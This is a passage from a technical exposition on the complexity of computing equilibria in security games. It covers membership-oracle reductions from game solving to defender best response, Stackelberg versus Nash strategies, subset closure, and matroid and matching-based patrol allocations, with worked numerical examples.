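Let P⁺ be the polytope of coverage probabilities that mixtures over E⁺ can produce. It is closed downwards, meaning that lowering any entry of a vector in P⁺, even to zero, gives another vector in P⁺. To lower the coverage of target i from x_i to a smaller number x_i′, take a mixture that produces x and draw an allocation from it. If the allocation covers target i, keep that target with probability x_i′/x_i and otherwise drop it. Dropping a target leaves a member of E⁺, and the coverage of the other targets stays the same. Repeating this step for other targets lowers several entries.

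Suppose we want to reduce the coverage of target 2 to 1/4 in the tour example, starting from (1/2, 1, 1/2). The original mixture uses each tour half the time. If we keep target 2 in each tour only a quarter of the time, each full tour has probability 1/8, and we cover target 1 alone with probability 3/8 and target 3 alone with probability 3/8. Targets 1 and 3 still have coverage 1/8 + 3/8 = 1/2.

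It follows that P⁺ contains exactly those non-negative vectors that some implementable vector matches or exceeds at every target. Games can test for that.

### One game tests one vector

Take any vector x with no negative entries. Xu builds a zero-sum game over the original set system E with these payoffs for the defender:

- if x_i > 0, then r_i = 1/x_i and c_i = 0;
- if x_i = 0, then r_i = 2 and c_i = 1.

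In both cases r_i exceeds c_i, so covering a target always helps, as the model requires. The vector x is in P⁺ exactly when the value of this game is at least 1.

Suppose the defender covers each target i with probability z_i. If x_i is positive, an attack on target i gives the defender an expected payoff of z_i/x_i, which is at least 1 exactly when z_i ≥ x_i. If x_i is zero, the payoff is 1 + z_i, which is always at least 1. The defender can therefore guarantee a payoff of at least 1 exactly when some implementable z is at least as large as x at every target, which is the condition for x to be in P⁺.

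We can check this with one guard and three targets. The vector (2/3, 1/3, 0), the optimal coverage in the earlier three-target game, gives r = (3/2, 3, 2) and c = (0, 0, 1). To guarantee a payoff of v, the defender needs coverage of at least 2v/3 at target 1 and v/3 at target 2. These add up to v, and one guard provides total coverage of at most 1, so v cannot exceed 1. The coverage (2/3, 1/3, 0) gives a payoff of 1 at all three targets, so the value is 1 and the vector passes.

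For (2/3, 2/3, 0), the payoffs are r = (3/2, 3/2, 2) and c = (0, 0, 1). The defender needs 2v/3 at each of the first two targets, or 4v/3 in total, so v is at most 3/4. Dividing the guard's time equally between targets 1 and 2 achieves 3/4. The vector therefore fails, and the defender can supply at most three quarters of the coverage x requires.

| Guard's options | Vector x | r | c | Value | In P⁺? |
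|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one target | (2/3, 1/3, 0) | (3/2, 3, 2) | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | yes |
| Any one target | (2/3, 2/3, 0) | (3/2, 3/2, 2) | (0, 0, 1) | 3/4 | no |
| Tour 1–2 or tour 2–3 | (1/2, 0, 1/2) | (2, 2, 2) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | yes |
| Tour 1–2 or tour 2–3 | (2/3, 1/2, 2/3) | (3/2, 2, 3/2) | (0, 0, 0) | 3/4 | no |

The vector x in the last row fails because no tour includes both target 1 and target 3, so their coverage probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. It fails even though its entries add up to less than 2, the number of targets every tour covers. The game algorithm accounts for this limit on targets 1 and 3 by solving the game over E, so nobody has to write it as an inequality.

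### From membership tests to the heaviest allocation

The membership test only decides whether a point lies in P⁺, but solving the DBR means finding the point of P⁺ with the largest weight. Xu therefore uses another theorem of Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver: if some point of a polytope is known, a polynomial-time membership test yields a polynomial-time algorithm for maximising any linear function over the polytope. For P⁺, the known point can be the zero vector, which corresponds to guarding nothing.

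The ellipsoid method needs a cut, and the difficulty is to get one from yes-or-no answers. *Efficient Convex Optimization with Membership Oracles* (Lee, Sidford and Vempala, 2017) gives a way to do this. The algorithm takes a line from a point inside the region to a point outside it and finds where the line leaves the region by repeatedly halving the interval, which takes about one test per binary digit. It then shifts the starting point slightly along each of the n axes and measures the exit distance again. The changes in distance give the tilt of the surface, and therefore a plane with the region on one side, up to a small error. The surface may have a kink at the chosen spot, so the algorithm picks the spot at random, since most small patches of the surface are nearly flat.

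Each cut takes about n tests and the whole optimisation about n², ignoring logarithmic factors. The original reduction appears to need at least n^10. With 100 targets, that is about ten thousand games compared with 10^20. Both counts are polynomial, which is all the theorem requires. The faster algorithm is randomised and gives approximate answers.

Like the theorem on separation, this step needs a known ball inside the region, although *Geometric Methods in Combinatorial Optimization* notes that weaker conditions are enough for polytopes whose corners consist of zeros and ones. P⁺ contains such a ball. Targets that no allocation covers can be left out, because their weights are irrelevant. If the defender picks uniformly at random among n allocations, one covering each target, every target has coverage of at least 1/n. P⁺ therefore contains all vectors with entries between 0 and 1/n, which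 include a small ball. The original polytope P may not contain a ball, as in the tour example, where it is a line segment.

If the game algorithm also returns the attacker's optimal strategy y, then y provides the cut directly. Suppose x fails the test, so that the value v is below 1. Against y, no allocation gives the defender more than v on average, but coverage x would give exactly 1 at every target, and hence 1 on average. With w_i = y_i (r_i − c_i), the weight w·x is therefore larger than w·e for every allocation e. In the failed example above, y is (1/2, 1/2, 0) and the weights are (3/4, 3/4, 0). No placement of the guard has a weight above 3/4, while x has a weight of 1. The cut is (3/4)z_1 + (3/4)z_2 ≤ 3/4, or z_1 + z_2 ≤ 1, which x violates. Xu's proof does not use y, so it establishes the stronger result that computing only the value of the games is already as hard as the DBR.

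Wang and Shroff (2017), in *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources*, object that the membership route makes the running time depend on the description length of the set system, and offer a proof that avoids this. The dependence matters little here, because every corner of P⁺ is a list of n zeros and ones, so the inequalities for its faces have coefficients whose number of digits is polynomial in n. Their proof also treats solving the game's linear program as equivalent to separating over its feasible region. That equivalence holds for algorithms that can handle every linear objective, but a game algorithm handles only one. Xu and colleagues pointed out the same gap in 2014, and closing it requires a further argument, such as the cut from the attacker's strategy.

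### A tiny weight on every target

The optimisation returns a heaviest member of E⁺, which may still be a subset that the rules do not allow. In the tour example with weights (1, 0, 0), target 1 alone has weight 1, and so does the tour through targets 1 and 2. An algorithm working over E⁺ may therefore return target 1 alone, even though no guard can make that trip.

Xu adds the same tiny amount ε to every weight, which makes all the weights positive. Leaving a target out of an allocation now always lowers its total weight, so the heaviest member of E⁺ cannot be a strict subset of an allowed allocation and must itself be allowed.

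The addition must also be too small to make a worse allocation beat a better one. If the weights take q binary digits to write down, two allocations with different total weights differ by at least 2^(−q). Xu sets ε = 2^(−q)/(2n). An allocation covers at most n targets, so it gains at most 2^(−q)/2, half of the smallest possible difference, and the extra weight can only break ties. ε has only polynomially many digits, so it does not slow the algorithm down much.

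If the weights are whole numbers, unequal total weights differ by at least 1, so ε = 1/(2n) is small enough. With three targets, ε = 1/6. In the tour example with weights (1, 0, 0), target 1 alone now has weight 7/6, the tour through 1 and 2 has weight 8/6, and the tour through 2 and 3 has weight 2/6. The algorithm correctly returns the tour through 1 and 2 as the best response.

To solve a DBR problem with a game algorithm, one adds ε to the weights and maximises over P⁺, solving one game for each membership test. The number of games is polynomial and their payoffs have polynomially many digits, so if each game can be solved in polynomial time, the best response can be found in polynomial time too.

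### Fixed rules, varying payoffs

The reduction keeps the set system E fixed. It adds no targets, guards or tours, and every game it solves has the same allowed allocations as the original DBR problem. The payoffs change with every test, because they depend on the vector being tested and not on the real airport or harbour. The reduction therefore needs an algorithm that solves the game for whatever payoffs the tests produce, not only for one airport's real payoffs.

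(A single set system has a fixed finite size, so polynomial running time makes sense only for a family of them, such as "any k of n targets" for all k and n. The statement "the DBR over E is NP-hard" is shorthand for a claim about such a family.)

Hence, if the DBR over E is NP-hard, no polynomial-time algorithm solves all zero-sum games over E, unless P = NP. A particular game, or a restricted class of payoffs, may still be easy. Solving the games in general remains hard even when every c_i is 0 or 1, because the reduction uses only such games. Zero-sum games are a special case of games in which the two sides may value targets differently, so computing Stackelberg and Nash equilibria in those games is also hard. Xu proved equivalence theorems for both kinds of equilibrium. These results concern exact solutions, and how approximate best responses relate to approximate equilibria is a separate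 question.

### An easy game with a hard best response

Xu gives an example in which restricting the payoffs changes how hard the game is to solve. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by lines, called edges. In a complete graph, every pair of vertices is joined. The attacker strikes an edge, and the defender places k guards on vertices, each covering all the edges that meet there. The edges could be roads, with the guards standing at junctions. The game is zero-sum, and the defender gets 1 if a guard covers the attacked edge and 0 otherwise.

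The DBR problem here is to choose k vertices that cover the largest total weight of edges. This is NP-hard because it includes the vertex cover problem, which asks whether some k vertices of a graph G touch all of its edges. If we take the complete graph on the vertices of G and give weight 1 to the edges of G and weight 0 to the others, then G has a vertex cover of size k exactly when the best response covers every edge of weight 1.

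Yet the game has a trivial solution that requires no search through the placements. The defender chooses the k vertices uniformly at random. With five vertices and two guards there are 10 edges. The guards miss only the 3 edges among the other three vertices, so every placement covers 7 of the 10. If the defender chooses the placement at random, each edge has coverage 7/10 by symmetry. If the attacker chooses an edge at random, no placement does better than 7/10. Each side guarantees 7/10, so both strategies are optimal. The same argument works for any number of vertices. With 100 vertices and 10 guards, the value is 945/4950, or about 0.19.

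Best responses are hard to find against lopsided attacks, such as attacks on only the edges of G, but the attacker does not need them in equilibrium. Against the uniform attack, every placement is a best response.

This does not contradict the theorem, because every edge has the same payoffs. When payoffs vary between edges, the problem is hard again, as a single membership test shows. Let x be 1 on the edges of G and 0 on the others. The test game then has r = 1 and c = 0 on the edges of G, and r = 2 and c = 1 elsewhere. Its value is at least 1 only if the defender can cover every edge of G with certainty. Every placement the defender uses must then touch all of G's edges, so G has a vertex cover of size k. Conversely, if G has such a cover, always placing the guards there guarantees the defender 1. An algorithm for these games would therefore solve the vertex cover problem.

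For example, suppose G is a ring of five edges in the complete graph on five vertices. Two guards can cover at most four edges of the ring. If they choose at random among the five pairs of vertices that are not neighbours on the ring, they cover each ring edge with probability 4/5. They can't do better against an attacker who strikes a ring edge uniformly at random, so the value is 4/5 and two guards are too few. With three guards the value is at least 1, because three well-chosen vertices touch every edge of the ring.

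The uniform game also shows that a method can solve a game without computing best responses. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games* (2024) develops such methods for zero-sum games in which finding a best response may be NP-hard. They use good-enough responses, which need only achieve the value of the game against the opponent's current strategy. These are easy to find on the complete graph. Whatever the attack probabilities are, a random pair of the five vertices stops the attack with probability 7/10, so some pair does at least that well. The defender can find such a pair by placing the first guard at the vertex that gives the best average result when the second guard is placed at random, and then choosing the best vertex for the second guard. Neither choice can bring the average probability of stopping the attack below 7/10.

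When all ships and all times are worth the same, Xu and colleagues can also solve their patrol-boat game without going through the DBR. A greedy algorithm finds the smallest number K₀ of patrol routes that would protect every ship at all times, and a defender with K < K₀ boats sends them on K of these routes chosen at random. Each ship is then protected with probability K/K₀ at any moment, and no strategy can guarantee more. In their experiments, the method was optimal when all targets had equal value, and its solutions got worse as the values became more unequal.

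## Stackelberg and Nash equilibria when the two sides value targets differently

When the two sides value targets differently, the defender's Stackelberg and Nash strategies can differ, and each equilibrium needs its own algorithm. According to Xu's equivalence theorems, a fast DBR algorithm is enough to find a Nash equilibrium quickly for every set system. For Stackelberg equilibria, E must also meet a further condition, because the calculation can put a negative weight on one target and the DBR problem only allows non-negative weights.

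### One linear program for each target

The method for games written as tables, which finds the best commitment for each possible target of the attack and keeps the best of the results, also works with coverage probabilities. For target j, the linear program is:

maximise r_j x_j + c_j (1 − x_j)

subject to

- ζ_j x_j + ρ_j (1 − x_j) ≥ ζ_i x_i + ρ_i (1 − x_i) for every other target i,
- x_i = Σ_e p_e e_i for every target i,
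- Σ_e p_e = 1, and p_e ≥ 0 for every allocation e in E.

The first line of constraints ensures that the attacker does at least as well at j as at any other target, and the other two lines are the same as in the zero-sum program. Some of the n programs may have no solution, because some targets may not be the attacker's best choice under any allowed coverage.

Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues give an example with four targets and one guard, who can tour either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4.

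| Target | Defender's payoff (covered, uncovered) | Attacker's payoff (covered, uncovered) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 9 | 2, 5 |
| 2 | −2, −3 | 3, 4 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 4 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The defender would much prefer an attack on target 1. If the guard takes the tour of targets 1 and 2 with probability q, the attacker gets 5 − 3q at target 1, 4 − q at target 2 and q at targets 3 and 4.

The program for target 1 requires 5 − 3q ≥ 4 − q, so q is at most 1/2, and the defender's best payoff is 9 + 1/2 = 9.5, at q = 1/2. The program for target 2 requires q to be at least 1/2, and the defender's best payoff is −2, at q = 1. The programs for targets 3 and 4 have no solution, since 5 − 3q is always larger than q. The best commitment is therefore to use each tour half the time.

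### The weight on the attacked target

Each program has a variable for every allocation, so the algorithm works with its dual, as it did in the zero-sum case. The dual has one variable z_i ≥ 0 for each target i other than j. This variable measures how much the defender would gain if the requirement that the attacker prefer j to i became slightly looser. The dual program is:

minimise c_j + Σ_{i≠j} z_i (ρ_j − ρ_i) + t

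subject to w·e ≤ t for every allocation e in E, where

- w_i = z_i (ρ_i − ζ_i) for every target i other than j,
- w_j = (r_j − c_j) − (ρ_j − ζ_j) Σ_{i≠j} z_i.

To check the constraints, the algorithm again has to find the allocation with the largest total weight. The weights on targets other than j are never negative, because covering those targets makes j relatively more attractive to the attacker. Covering j helps the defender by r_j − c_j if j is attacked, but it also makes j less attractive, which tightens the requirement that j be at least as attractive as every other target. If the second effect is larger, w_j is negative.

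This happens in the example, where the optimal dual solution for target 1 has z_2 = 1/2 and z_3 = z_4 = 0. The weights are therefore (1 − 3/2, 1/2, 0, 0) = (−1/2, 1/2, 0, 0). Both tours have total weight 0, so t = 0 and the dual value is 9 + 1/2 × (5 − 4) = 9.5, the same as before.

Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr derive these weights for the case they solve with a matching algorithm. Their final formula for w_j leaves out the term r_j − c_j, which appears in an earlier line of the derivation and without which w_j could never be positive. The negative weight is not a problem in their case because they assume that a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of it, which makes the allocations subset-closed. The algorithm can therefore replace the negative weight with zero, call the ordinary oracle, and drop target j from the answer if it appears. The result is an allowed allocation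 with the largest total weight.

Without subset closure, the guard may not be able to drop the target. In the example, a weight of zero on target 1 makes the first tour appear to be worth 1/2, but the guard cannot visit target 2 without also visiting target 1.

### An easy best response with a hard Stackelberg equilibrium

Some such condition is necessary, as the following counterexample shows. It is a derivation from the definitions and not a published result.

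Suppose E contains one allocation that covers every target, which we call the lockdown, and a family F of ordinary patrols that never cover target j. Target j is a decoy that the defender would like the attacker to choose. The payoffs are as follows.

| Target | Defender's payoff (covered, uncovered) | Attacker's payoff (covered, uncovered) |
|---|---|---|
| j | 10, 9 | −1, 1 |
| every other target | 0, −1 | 0, 1 |

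The DBR over E is trivial when no weight is negative. The lockdown covers everything, so it is always a best response, and an oracle can return it without reading the weights.

To find the best commitment, let the defender use the lockdown with probability q and a mixture of patrols from F the rest of the time. Let f_i be the probability that a patrol drawn from this mixture covers target i. The attacker gets 1 − 2q at the decoy and (1 − q)(1 − f_i) at any other target i. The attacker therefore strikes the decoy if

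1 − 2q ≥ (1 − q)(1 − f_i) for every i other than j.

If f is the smallest of the f_i, this simplifies to q ≤ f/(1 + f). The defender gets 9 + q from an attack on the decoy and at most 0 from an attack anywhere else, so the defender wants f to be as large as possible. Let v be the highest coverage that patrols from F alone can guarantee at every target other than j. The best commitment then gives the defender 9 + v/(1 + v).

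With three other targets and patrols that each cover one of them, v is 1/3 and the commitment is worth 9.25 to the defender. The defender uses the lockdown and each of the three patrols a quarter of the time. The attacker's expected payoff is then 1/2 at every target, and under the tie-breaking rule the attacker chooses the decoy. If the defender always played the lockdown, which is the best response, the attacker would get −1 at the decoy and 0 elsewhere, and the defender would get 0.

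Computing the value of the best commitment is at least as hard as computing v, which can itself be hard. Suppose there are m other targets and m/3 identical guards, each of whom can cover one group of three targets from a given list. Deciding whether some m/3 groups cover all m targets is NP-hard, and Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr use the same problem to prove a hardness result about schedules. If such groups exist, v = 1 and the best commitment is worth exactly 9.5. If they do not, every patrol misses at least one target, so v is at most 1 − 1/m and the best commitment is worth less than 9.5. Computing the strong Stackelberg equilibrium over E is therefore NP-hard, although the DBR over E is trivial to compute.

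This contradicts Theorem 5.1 in Xu, unless P = NP. According to the theorem, for any set system E, a polynomial-time algorithm for the Stackelberg equilibrium exists if and only if one exists for the DBR. The "only if" half is sound, because zero-sum games are a special case. For the "if" half, Xu uses the n linear programs above and writes that it is "not hard to check" that a DBR algorithm separates over their duals. But Xu defines the DBR only for non-negative weights, and separating over the duals can require a negative weight.

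The theorem holds if E is subset-closed, or if the oracle accepts weights of either sign, which is how Wang and Shroff define theirs. An even weaker requirement is enough, namely that the oracle can find both the best allocation that includes target j and the best one that avoids it. An ordinary oracle can already do the first if we give j a very large positive weight, but it may not be able to do the second. The algorithm then compares the two allocations using the true value of w_j and keeps the better one.

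Many realistic rules meet this requirement without being subset-closed. For example, if each guard takes one tour from a list, deleting every tour through j leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. The counterexample works because the only easy allocation is the one that covers the decoy.

### Turning a Nash equilibrium into a zero-sum one

Nash equilibria require no such condition. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues proved that for every security game there is a zero-sum game in which the defender has the same Nash equilibrium strategies. The zero-sum game keeps the attacker's payoffs and sets the defender's to their negatives, −ζ_i if target i is covered and −ρ_i if it is not.

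The attacker's probabilities have to change too. If the attacker strikes target i with probability y_i in the original game, the matching probability in the partner game is

ȳ_i = (1/λ) × y_i (r_i − c_i)/(ρ_i − ζ_i),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The pair (x, y) is a Nash equilibrium of the original game exactly when (x, ȳ) is a minimax equilibrium of its partner.

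The proof has two parts, one for each player. The DBR weight on target i is y_i (r_i − c_i) in the original game and ȳ_i (ρ_i − ζ_i) in the partner game. By the formula, the second is the first divided by λ. Since λ is the same for every target, the defender's best responses to y in the original game are the same as those to ȳ in the partner game. The attacker's payoffs are the same in both games, and y and ȳ put positive probability on the same targets, so y is a best response to x exactly when ȳ is.

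One of their examples has three targets and a guard who can stand at any of them. The attacker gets 1 from an unguarded target and 0 from a guarded one. The defender gets 1, 2 or 3 for catching the attacker at target 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. In the partner game all three targets are alike, so both sides choose each one a third of the time. Dividing the attacker's probabilities by 1, 2 and 3 and rescaling converts them back to the original game, giving (6/11, 3/11, 2/11). Every target then has weight 6/11, so the guard has no reason to prefer one over another.

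In equilibrium the guard visits all three targets equally often, even though catching the attacker at target 3 is worth three times as much to the defender as at target 1. The defender's payoffs do not affect the defender's Nash strategies, only how the attacker divides the attacks. As Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues point out, the attacker therefore needs to know the defender's payoffs in the simultaneous game. An attacker who can watch the patrols needs to know only the coverage probabilities, an assumption that is easier to justify in practice.

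The algorithm computes one Nash equilibrium by solving the partner game with the DBR oracle and converting the attacker's probabilities back to the original game. It works for any E because all the weights in this calculation are non-negative. In the decoy game above, always using the lockdown is a Nash strategy and is trivial to find. The Stackelberg strategy gives the defender more than 9, compared with 0 from the Nash strategy, but finding it is NP-hard.

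In general two-player games written as a table, a Stackelberg equilibrium can be computed in polynomial time, while Nash equilibria appear to be harder to compute. Conitzer notes that this order of difficulty "seems reversed" in security games with several types of attacker. The decoy game shows that it can be reversed with a single type.

### The best and worst Nash equilibria for the defender

A game may have many Nash equilibria, and if each player picks a strategy from a different one, the two strategies may not form an equilibrium. But in security games, if (x, y) and (x′, y′) are equilibria, so are (x, y′) and (x′, y). Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues derive this interchangeability from the zero-sum partner game, since all zero-sum games have it. The defender can therefore choose any equilibrium strategy without guessing which equilibrium the attacker has chosen.

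The attacker gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, but the defender's payoff can differ between equilibria. In another of their examples, one guard protects two targets. If target 1 is attacked, the defender gets 1 and the attacker gets 1 when the guard is there, and they get 0 and 2 otherwise. If target 2 is attacked, the defender gets 2 and the attacker gets 0 when the guard is there, and they get 0 and 1 otherwise. In every equilibrium the guard stays at target 1, so the attacker gets 1 from attacking either target.

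The guard has no reason to leave target 1 as long as its weight, y_1, is at least target 2's weight, 2y_2, so the attacker's equilibrium strategies are those with y_1 between 2/3 and 1. The guard catches every attack on target 1 and none on target 2, so the defender's payoff is y_1, which ranges from 2/3 in the worst equilibrium to 1 in the best.

Xu showed that the best and worst equilibria can be computed in polynomial time for any E with a polynomial-time DBR algorithm. The difficulty is that the defender's best payoff against y is a maximum over all allocations, so it is convex in y, and convex functions are hard to maximise in general. In the example, this payoff is the larger of y_1 and 2y_2, which falls as y_1 rises to 2/3 and then rises again. On the attacker's equilibrium strategies, however, it equals y_1, which is linear.

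The same thing happens in every security game. Let x̃ be one equilibrium strategy for the defender. By interchangeability, x̃ is a best response to every equilibrium strategy y of the attacker. The defender's payoff is therefore always U_d(x̃, y), which is linear in y because x̃ does not change. (Xu reaches the same conclusion by a longer calculation with the value of the partner game.)

It remains to describe the attacker's equilibrium strategies. A probability vector y is one of them if it satisfies two conditions:

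- y is a best response to x̃, so it only puts probability on targets that pay the attacker most;
- x̃ is a best response to y, so w·x̃ ≥ w·e for every allocation e in E, where w_i = y_i (r_i − c_i).

The algorithm can check the first condition target by target. The second condition has one inequality for every allocation, and a single DBR call with non-negative weights checks them all. The ellipsoid method can then maximise or minimise the defender's payoff over this set. Xu adds that every payoff between the worst and the best occurs in some equilibrium, which the same method can find. In the example, the defender's payoff is 0.8 when the attacker strikes target 1 with probability 0.8.

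These problems are much harder in general two-player games, even when the payoff table is small enough to write down. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, proved that finding even one Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, because if a path through a huge graph has one end, it must have another. No known polynomial-time algorithm finds the other end in general.

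Known polynomial-time algorithms approximate Nash equilibria only to a limited accuracy. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating, where payoffs lie between 0 and 1. For two players, the smallest ε that a polynomial-time algorithm can currently guarantee is about 0.3095, from Li and Li (2026), *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, prove that for every fixed ε below 1 there is a number of players at which no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee ε, assuming that the basic problem of PPAD takes nearly exponential time.

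*Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm, proves that two questions about two-player games are NP-hard: whether some equilibrium gives the first player at least a certain payoff, and whether the first player uses a particular strategy in some equilibrium. In a security game with an easy DBR, both questions are easy for the attacker's choice of target, because finding the largest y_i over the attacker's equilibrium strategies is another linear optimisation over the same set.

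### When a Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy

A defender may not know whether the attacker has watched the patrols. This matters little if the best commitment is also a Nash strategy, because the same patrol plan then works in both cases. In the four-target example, the best commitment uses each tour half the time and is not a Nash strategy. If the attacker chooses without seeing the coverage, targets 3 and 4 are never worth attacking, since the attacker gets at most 1 from them and at least 3 from target 2. The guard therefore always takes the tour of 1 and 2, the attacker strikes target 2, and the defender gets −2 instead of 9.5.

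Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues proved that if the allocations are subset-closed, every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy. We know from the partner game that the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that hold the attacker's best payoff to its minimum, a*. So it is enough to prove that every Stackelberg strategy also does this.

Suppose that an optimal commitment x leaves the attacker with more than a*. Let T be the set of targets that tie for the attacker's best payoff under x, and let x* be a strategy that holds the attacker to a*. Every target in T pays the attacker less under x* than under x, so x* must cover each of them more heavily. Starting from x*, the defender can lower the coverage of the targets in T until each pays slightly more than a*, because subset closure guarantees that some mixed strategy produces the lowered coverage. The attacker still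 strikes a target in T, but each of these now has more cover than under x, so the defender does better and x was not optimal.

If the guard in the example can skip stops, the best commitment becomes always covering target 2 and also covering target 1 two thirds of the time. Targets 1 and 2 then both give the attacker 3, and the attacker strikes target 1, which gives the defender 9⅔. This commitment is also a Nash strategy, but in the Nash equilibrium the attacker strikes target 2 and the defender gets −2. The defender's payoff therefore still depends on what the attacker can see, even though, by the theorem, the defender can use the same plan in both cases.

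The condition holds at Los Angeles airport, where each unit covers a single place. It fails for air marshals, who have to fly complete tours. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues consider whether a marshal could leave a flight uncovered by travelling on it as an ordinary passenger. This would work only if the marshal could commit to not intervening in a hijacking and the attacker believed it.

They also tested how often the condition matters in random games with ten targets, tours of two or three targets, and no subset closure. For each setting they generated 1,000 games, computed a Stackelberg strategy and used a linear program to check whether any attacker strategy would make it part of a Nash equilibrium. Fewer than 6 per cent of games had no such attacker strategy, and these cases disappeared as the number of available tours grew.

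### Ties that the defender cannot break

Subset closure also matters for the tie-breaking rule in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The usual justification for the rule is that the defender can adjust the coverage slightly to make the attacker strictly prefer the target the rule selects. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, show that this can be impossible when guards have fixed schedules, as in a game where a single guard can either tour targets 1, 2 and 3 or stand at target 4.

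| Target | Defender's payoff (covered, uncovered) | Attacker's payoff (covered, uncovered) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| 2 | 100, 0 | −2, 2 |
| 3 | 2, −2 | −3, 3 |
| 4 | 30, −3 | −8, 4 |

In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the guard divides the time equally. The attacker gets 0 at targets 1, 2 and 3, the tie-breaking rule selects target 2, and the defender's payoff is 50. But the attacker prefers target 3 if the guard takes the tour slightly less often, and target 1 if the guard takes it slightly more often. Target 2 is never strictly the attacker's best choice, so after any small adjustment the defender gets about 0. The best payoff the defender can count on is about 8.8, from taking the tour with a probability slightly above 9/14, which draws the attack to target 4.

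If the guard could leave target 2 out of some tours, the defender could cover targets 1 and 3 with probability 9/14 each, target 2 with probability 4/7 and target 4 with probability 5/14. Targets 1, 2 and 4 would then tie as the attacker's best choice, and skipping target 2 slightly more often would make it the only best choice, for a payoff of about 57. Guo and colleagues prove that under subset closure the defender can always break the tie this way, provided that the attacked target is covered with positive probability.

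Even when the defender can break the tie, getting too close to it is risky. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove that in a two-player game with randomly drawn payoffs, a best commitment that is randomised almost always leaves the follower with another best response that is worse for the leader. Their theorem assumes that every entry in the payoff table varies independently, which is not true of security games, but the four-target example has the same problem. At q = 1/2 the attacker is indifferent between target 1, which gives the defender 9.5, and target 2, which gives the defender −2.5.

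Guo and colleagues propose an alternative, the inducible Stackelberg equilibrium, which counts only payoffs that the defender can secure by a small adjustment. They compared it with the strong Stackelberg equilibrium on random games with 400 to 800 targets, three or five guards, and 18 to 30 schedules, without subset closure. Across ten settings, the defender's payoff in the strong equilibrium was higher than she could secure in 18 to 38 per cent of games. In 4 to 14 per cent, she could have secured more with a different strategy. The inducible equilibrium is no harder to compute, because the problem reduces in polynomial time to computing strong Stackelberg equilibria of games with the same schedules.

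## Assigning guards to single targets and to fixed schedules

By the equivalence theorems, the difficulty of a type of security game depends on its DBR problem, and therefore on which allocations the rules permit. If each guard protects a single target, the DBR problem is easy, even when the guards differ in which targets they can protect. If a guard covers several targets on one tour, small changes in the rules can make the problem NP-hard. For example, there is a fast algorithm for identical air marshals who each fly one round trip, but the problem is NP-hard if the marshals differ in which round trips they can fly.

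### Interchangeable guards and the greedy rule

When each of k guards can protect any target, the best response covers the k targets with the largest weights. Xu puts the checkpoints at Los Angeles airport in this category. A greedy algorithm finds the best response by going through the targets from heaviest to lightest, taking each one if the rules still allow it, and never reversing a choice.

The greedy method works here because the sets of targets that the guards can cover form a matroid. This means that any subset of an allowed set is also allowed, and that if A and B are both allowed and B has more members, some member of B outside A can be added to A to give another allowed set. The first condition holds because guards may stay idle. The second holds because the guards are interchangeable, so if A has fewer targets than B, at least one guard is free to cover a target in B that is not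 in A. A matroid of this kind is called a uniform matroid.

To see why the exchange property is enough, let g_1, g_2, ... be the greedy targets in decreasing order of weight, and let o_1, o_2, ... be the targets of any other allocation in the same order. Suppose that for some j, o_j is heavier than g_j or the greedy allocation has no jth target, and take the first such j. The set {o_1, ..., o_j} has one more member than {g_1, ..., g_(j−1)}, so one of its members can be added to the smaller set. That member weighs at least as much as o_j, so the greedy method would have added it before choosing g_j or stopping. This is a contradiction, so each o_j is matched by a g_j at least as heavy, and the other allocation's total weight cannot be larger.

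Among subset-closed systems, only matroids have this guarantee. If A and B violate the exchange property, the greedy method fails when each target in A has a weight slightly above 1, each remaining target in B has a weight of 1, and every other target has a weight of 0. It takes all of A and then cannot add any target with positive weight, although B has a greater total weight.

Some stricter rules still give a matroid. Suppose each district of a city has its own few officers, who can cover any target in that district. The greedy method goes through all the city's targets in order of weight and skips a target if its district has no officers left. Xu notes that security games over any matroid have polynomial-time algorithms.

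### Guards who can protect only certain targets

Xu's examples of restricted guards are police officers who can patrol only near their own station and forces that specialise in certain kinds of target. We can represent these restrictions as a bipartite graph, with guards on one side, targets on the other, and an edge between each guard and each target that the guard can protect. An allocation corresponds to a matching, which is a set of edges in which no two share a vertex. The DBR is then the problem of finding a maximum-weight matching, for which polynomial-time algorithms have existed since the 1950s.

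Suppose guard 1 can protect targets 1, 2 and 3, guard 2 can protect only targets 2 and 3, and the targets have weights 4, 5 and 1, respectively. Sending guard 1 to the heaviest target, target 2, leaves guard 2 with target 3, for a total of 6. The best response puts guard 1 at target 1 and guard 2 at target 2, for a total of 9.

The mistake was fixing too early which guard covers target 2. A greedy method still works if it only chooses the targets and leaves the assignment open. In the example, it first takes target 2, which either guard can cover. It then takes target 1, because guard 1 can move there while guard 2 takes over target 2. In general, the method can add a target if a chain of reassignments ends with an idle guard. One guard moves to the new target, another replaces the first, and so on until an idle guard fills the last opening.

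This method is correct because the coverable sets of targets form a matroid. When two matchings of different sizes are combined, their edges form separate paths and cycles, because each guard and each target has at most one edge from each matching. At least one path has more edges from the larger matching. It connects a guard who is idle in the smaller matching to a target that the smaller matching leaves uncovered. Switching the assignments along this path lets the smaller matching cover that target and keep all the targets it already covered.

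### A compact linear program and a table of probabilities

The DBR algorithm and column generation are enough to solve these games, but there is a more direct method. Let a_ji be the probability that guard j stands at target i. In the zero-sum case, the defender solves this linear program:

maximise u

subject to

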